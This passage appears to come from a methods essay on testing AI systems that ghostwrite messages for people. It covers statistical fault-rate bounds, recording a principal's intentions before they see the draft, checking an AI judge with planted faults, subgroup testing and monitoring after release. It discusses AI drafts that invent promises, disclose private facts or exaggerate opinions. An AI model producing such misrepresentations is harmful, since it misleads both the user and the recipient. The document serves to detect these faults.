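The value of 0.2 for ρ is an assumption. A test that finds no faults can't show whether faults cluster by person, so the developer has to estimate ρ from earlier versions or from milder faults. In the worst case, where ρ is 1, the 300 messages provide only as much information as 60 independent ones, and the upper bound on the fault rate is nearly 5%.

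Recruiting more principals helps more than collecting more messages from each. With ρ at 0.2, 100 principals with three messages each give an effective sample of 214 and a bound of 1.4%. Getting the same bound from 60 principals would take ten messages each, or 600 in all.

Requiring a result with no serious errors also has a drawback. A system that makes a serious error in one of every 200 messages on average would pass a test of 300 independent messages only 22% of the time. The developer could use a larger test and allow one or two errors, but should set that number beforehand.

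Testers comparing the system with the ghostwriter would need roughly 2,300 independent messages from each to reliably tell a 1% rate of serious faults from a 2% rate. With 300 from each, they can usefully compare the two only on more common problems, such as sentences the person disowns or exaggerated opinions.

### Why approval afterwards isn't enough

All of these figures depend on knowing what the principal meant, and asking them after they have read the letter is a poor way to find out. Weinberg kept a phrase from his personal model that he hadn't planned to say, and most of the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues did not change the AI's version of their opinions. A principal who reads "I've always loved the hall" may decide that it is true, even if they hadn't thought so before.

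That can be a benefit of a draft, because a good sentence sometimes helps people work out what they think. It's different when the letter has already been sent. Ana may agree on Friday that she loves the hall, but on Tuesday she hadn't decided to tell Marco so. She may also be reluctant to disown a letter he has already answered warmly.

Testers should therefore record her answers to the key questions *before she sees the message*. The best moment is just after she has written her notes. If they ask earlier, the questions will prompt her to write fuller notes than usual, and the test will be too easy. For the letter to Marco, they might ask:

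- Would you take another date without checking first? Which?
- How much do you want this hall, from 1 to 5?
- Are you accepting responsibility for last time?
- What shouldn't Marco find out?

Each question needs a "haven't decided" option. If Ana picks it for the date and the letter accepts the 21st, that is a fault even if she later decides the 21st suits her. Testers should count a fault when a sentence contradicts her early answer about a decision, promise, admission or private fact, even if she marks the sentence "mine".

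A developer can also measure the bias by randomly assigning some principals to answer only after reading the letter. Suppose 12% of letters contradict answers given before reading, but only 4% contradict answers given after. Reading the letter would then appear to hide two-thirds of the contradictions. A gap near that size would make satisfaction surveys almost useless as evidence of faithfulness.

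Early answers can be unreliable because people change their minds for ordinary reasons, and a question can make someone form an opinion on the spot. Testers can reduce the effect of changed minds by collecting early answers shortly before the test. They can also ask principals to explain any contradiction, while keeping it in the results whatever the explanation.

### Checking the AI judge

Human marking is slow, so developers will want an AI to score most of the letters. They first have to find out how many faults it misses, and its overall agreement with human markers is a misleading measure of this. If 1% of letters contain a serious fault, an AI that approves every letter will agree with a perfect human marker 99% of the time.

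A better method is to plant faults in letters and count how many the judge finds. Testers could take 200 letters that principals had approved and whose contents matched the early answers, then insert an invented promise in some, a private fact in others and an exaggerated opinion in the rest. The judge should also score unaltered letters, to show how often it raises false alarms. If it catches 160 of the 200 altered letters, its detection rate is 80%. A clean result from that judge on the 300 messages is then weaker evidence, which raises the bound from 1.8% to about 2.2% (1.8 / 0.8). Even that may be too low, because planted faults are probably easier to spot than natural ones.

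The judge should see the early answers, since otherwise it has to guess what Ana meant, much as the writer did. Ordinary software can help. Zhang and colleagues gave their AI judge the findings of programs that compared files before and after each run, so it didn't have to rely on the agent's account. For letters, the program that checks dates and sums against the notes could also check them against the early answers. People should still read every letter the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes.

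### People the average hides

A system may do well overall but represent some people poorly. The digital twins described earlier were less accurate for people with unusual views, and models tend to remove curtness and hesitation. Testers should therefore recruit principals who are blunt, write in a second language, hold minority opinions, or have notes that are hard to read.

A test also needs enough principals from each group. If ten of the 60 principals write in a second language, their 50 messages have an effective sample size of about 28 when the correlation between messages from the same person (ρ) is 0.2. Even if none of those messages has a fault, the upper bound on the group's fault rate is about 10%, which is far too high to call the system safe for that group.

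People who use communication devices may rely on such a system most, so leaving them out of testing would be a mistake. Testers can question those who choose their own words as they would any other principal. ASHA's 2018 statement also treats this group separately, since it doesn't apply to people who type without a helper's influence.

Testing is harder when a person can answer only through a helper. At Schenectady, the typists used facilitated typing to agree to take part, so the consent may have come from their helpers. The staff sensibly also got permission from parents, guardians or a committee. Similarly, a helper who supplies both the notes and the early answers can make a system look faithful to a person who contributed nothing.

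Testers could show such a principal something the helper hasn't seen and ask about it, with breaks and familiar surroundings to reduce stress. In its letter to the federal panel, ASHA asks for clear verification of this kind when a message concerns medical decisions, such as consent to treatment. ASAN's objection doesn't justify skipping the test, though it is a good reason not to presume the result.

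### After release

Test results apply only to the version the developer tested. The developer may later replace the model, connect new apps or rewrite the hidden prompt, and users who trust the product may write shorter notes. The developer should keep a fixed set of notes with the system's early answers to them, rerun the set after every change, and regularly add new cases so that engineers don't tune the product to the old ones.

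Complaints are a poor substitute for testing. If Marco wrongly believes that Ana has accepted all the blame, he has no reason to complain, and Ana may never find out. Users who agree to take part could occasionally answer two or three key questions before a message goes out, and a reviewer could compare the message with their answers. If the reviewer finds a false promise, the company can warn both people while there is still time to fix it.

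The company should decide in advance when to stop sending messages without review. Suppose it checks 300 messages a month, each from a different user, and suspends unreviewed sending if it finds four or more serious faults. If the rate stayed at one fault in 200 messages, it would raise a false alarm in about 7% of months. If an update raised the rate to 3%, it would catch the change within a month about 98% of the time. The company could limit the suspension to the kind of message that went wrong. For example, if the assistant started inventing promises, it could still send birthday greetings without review.
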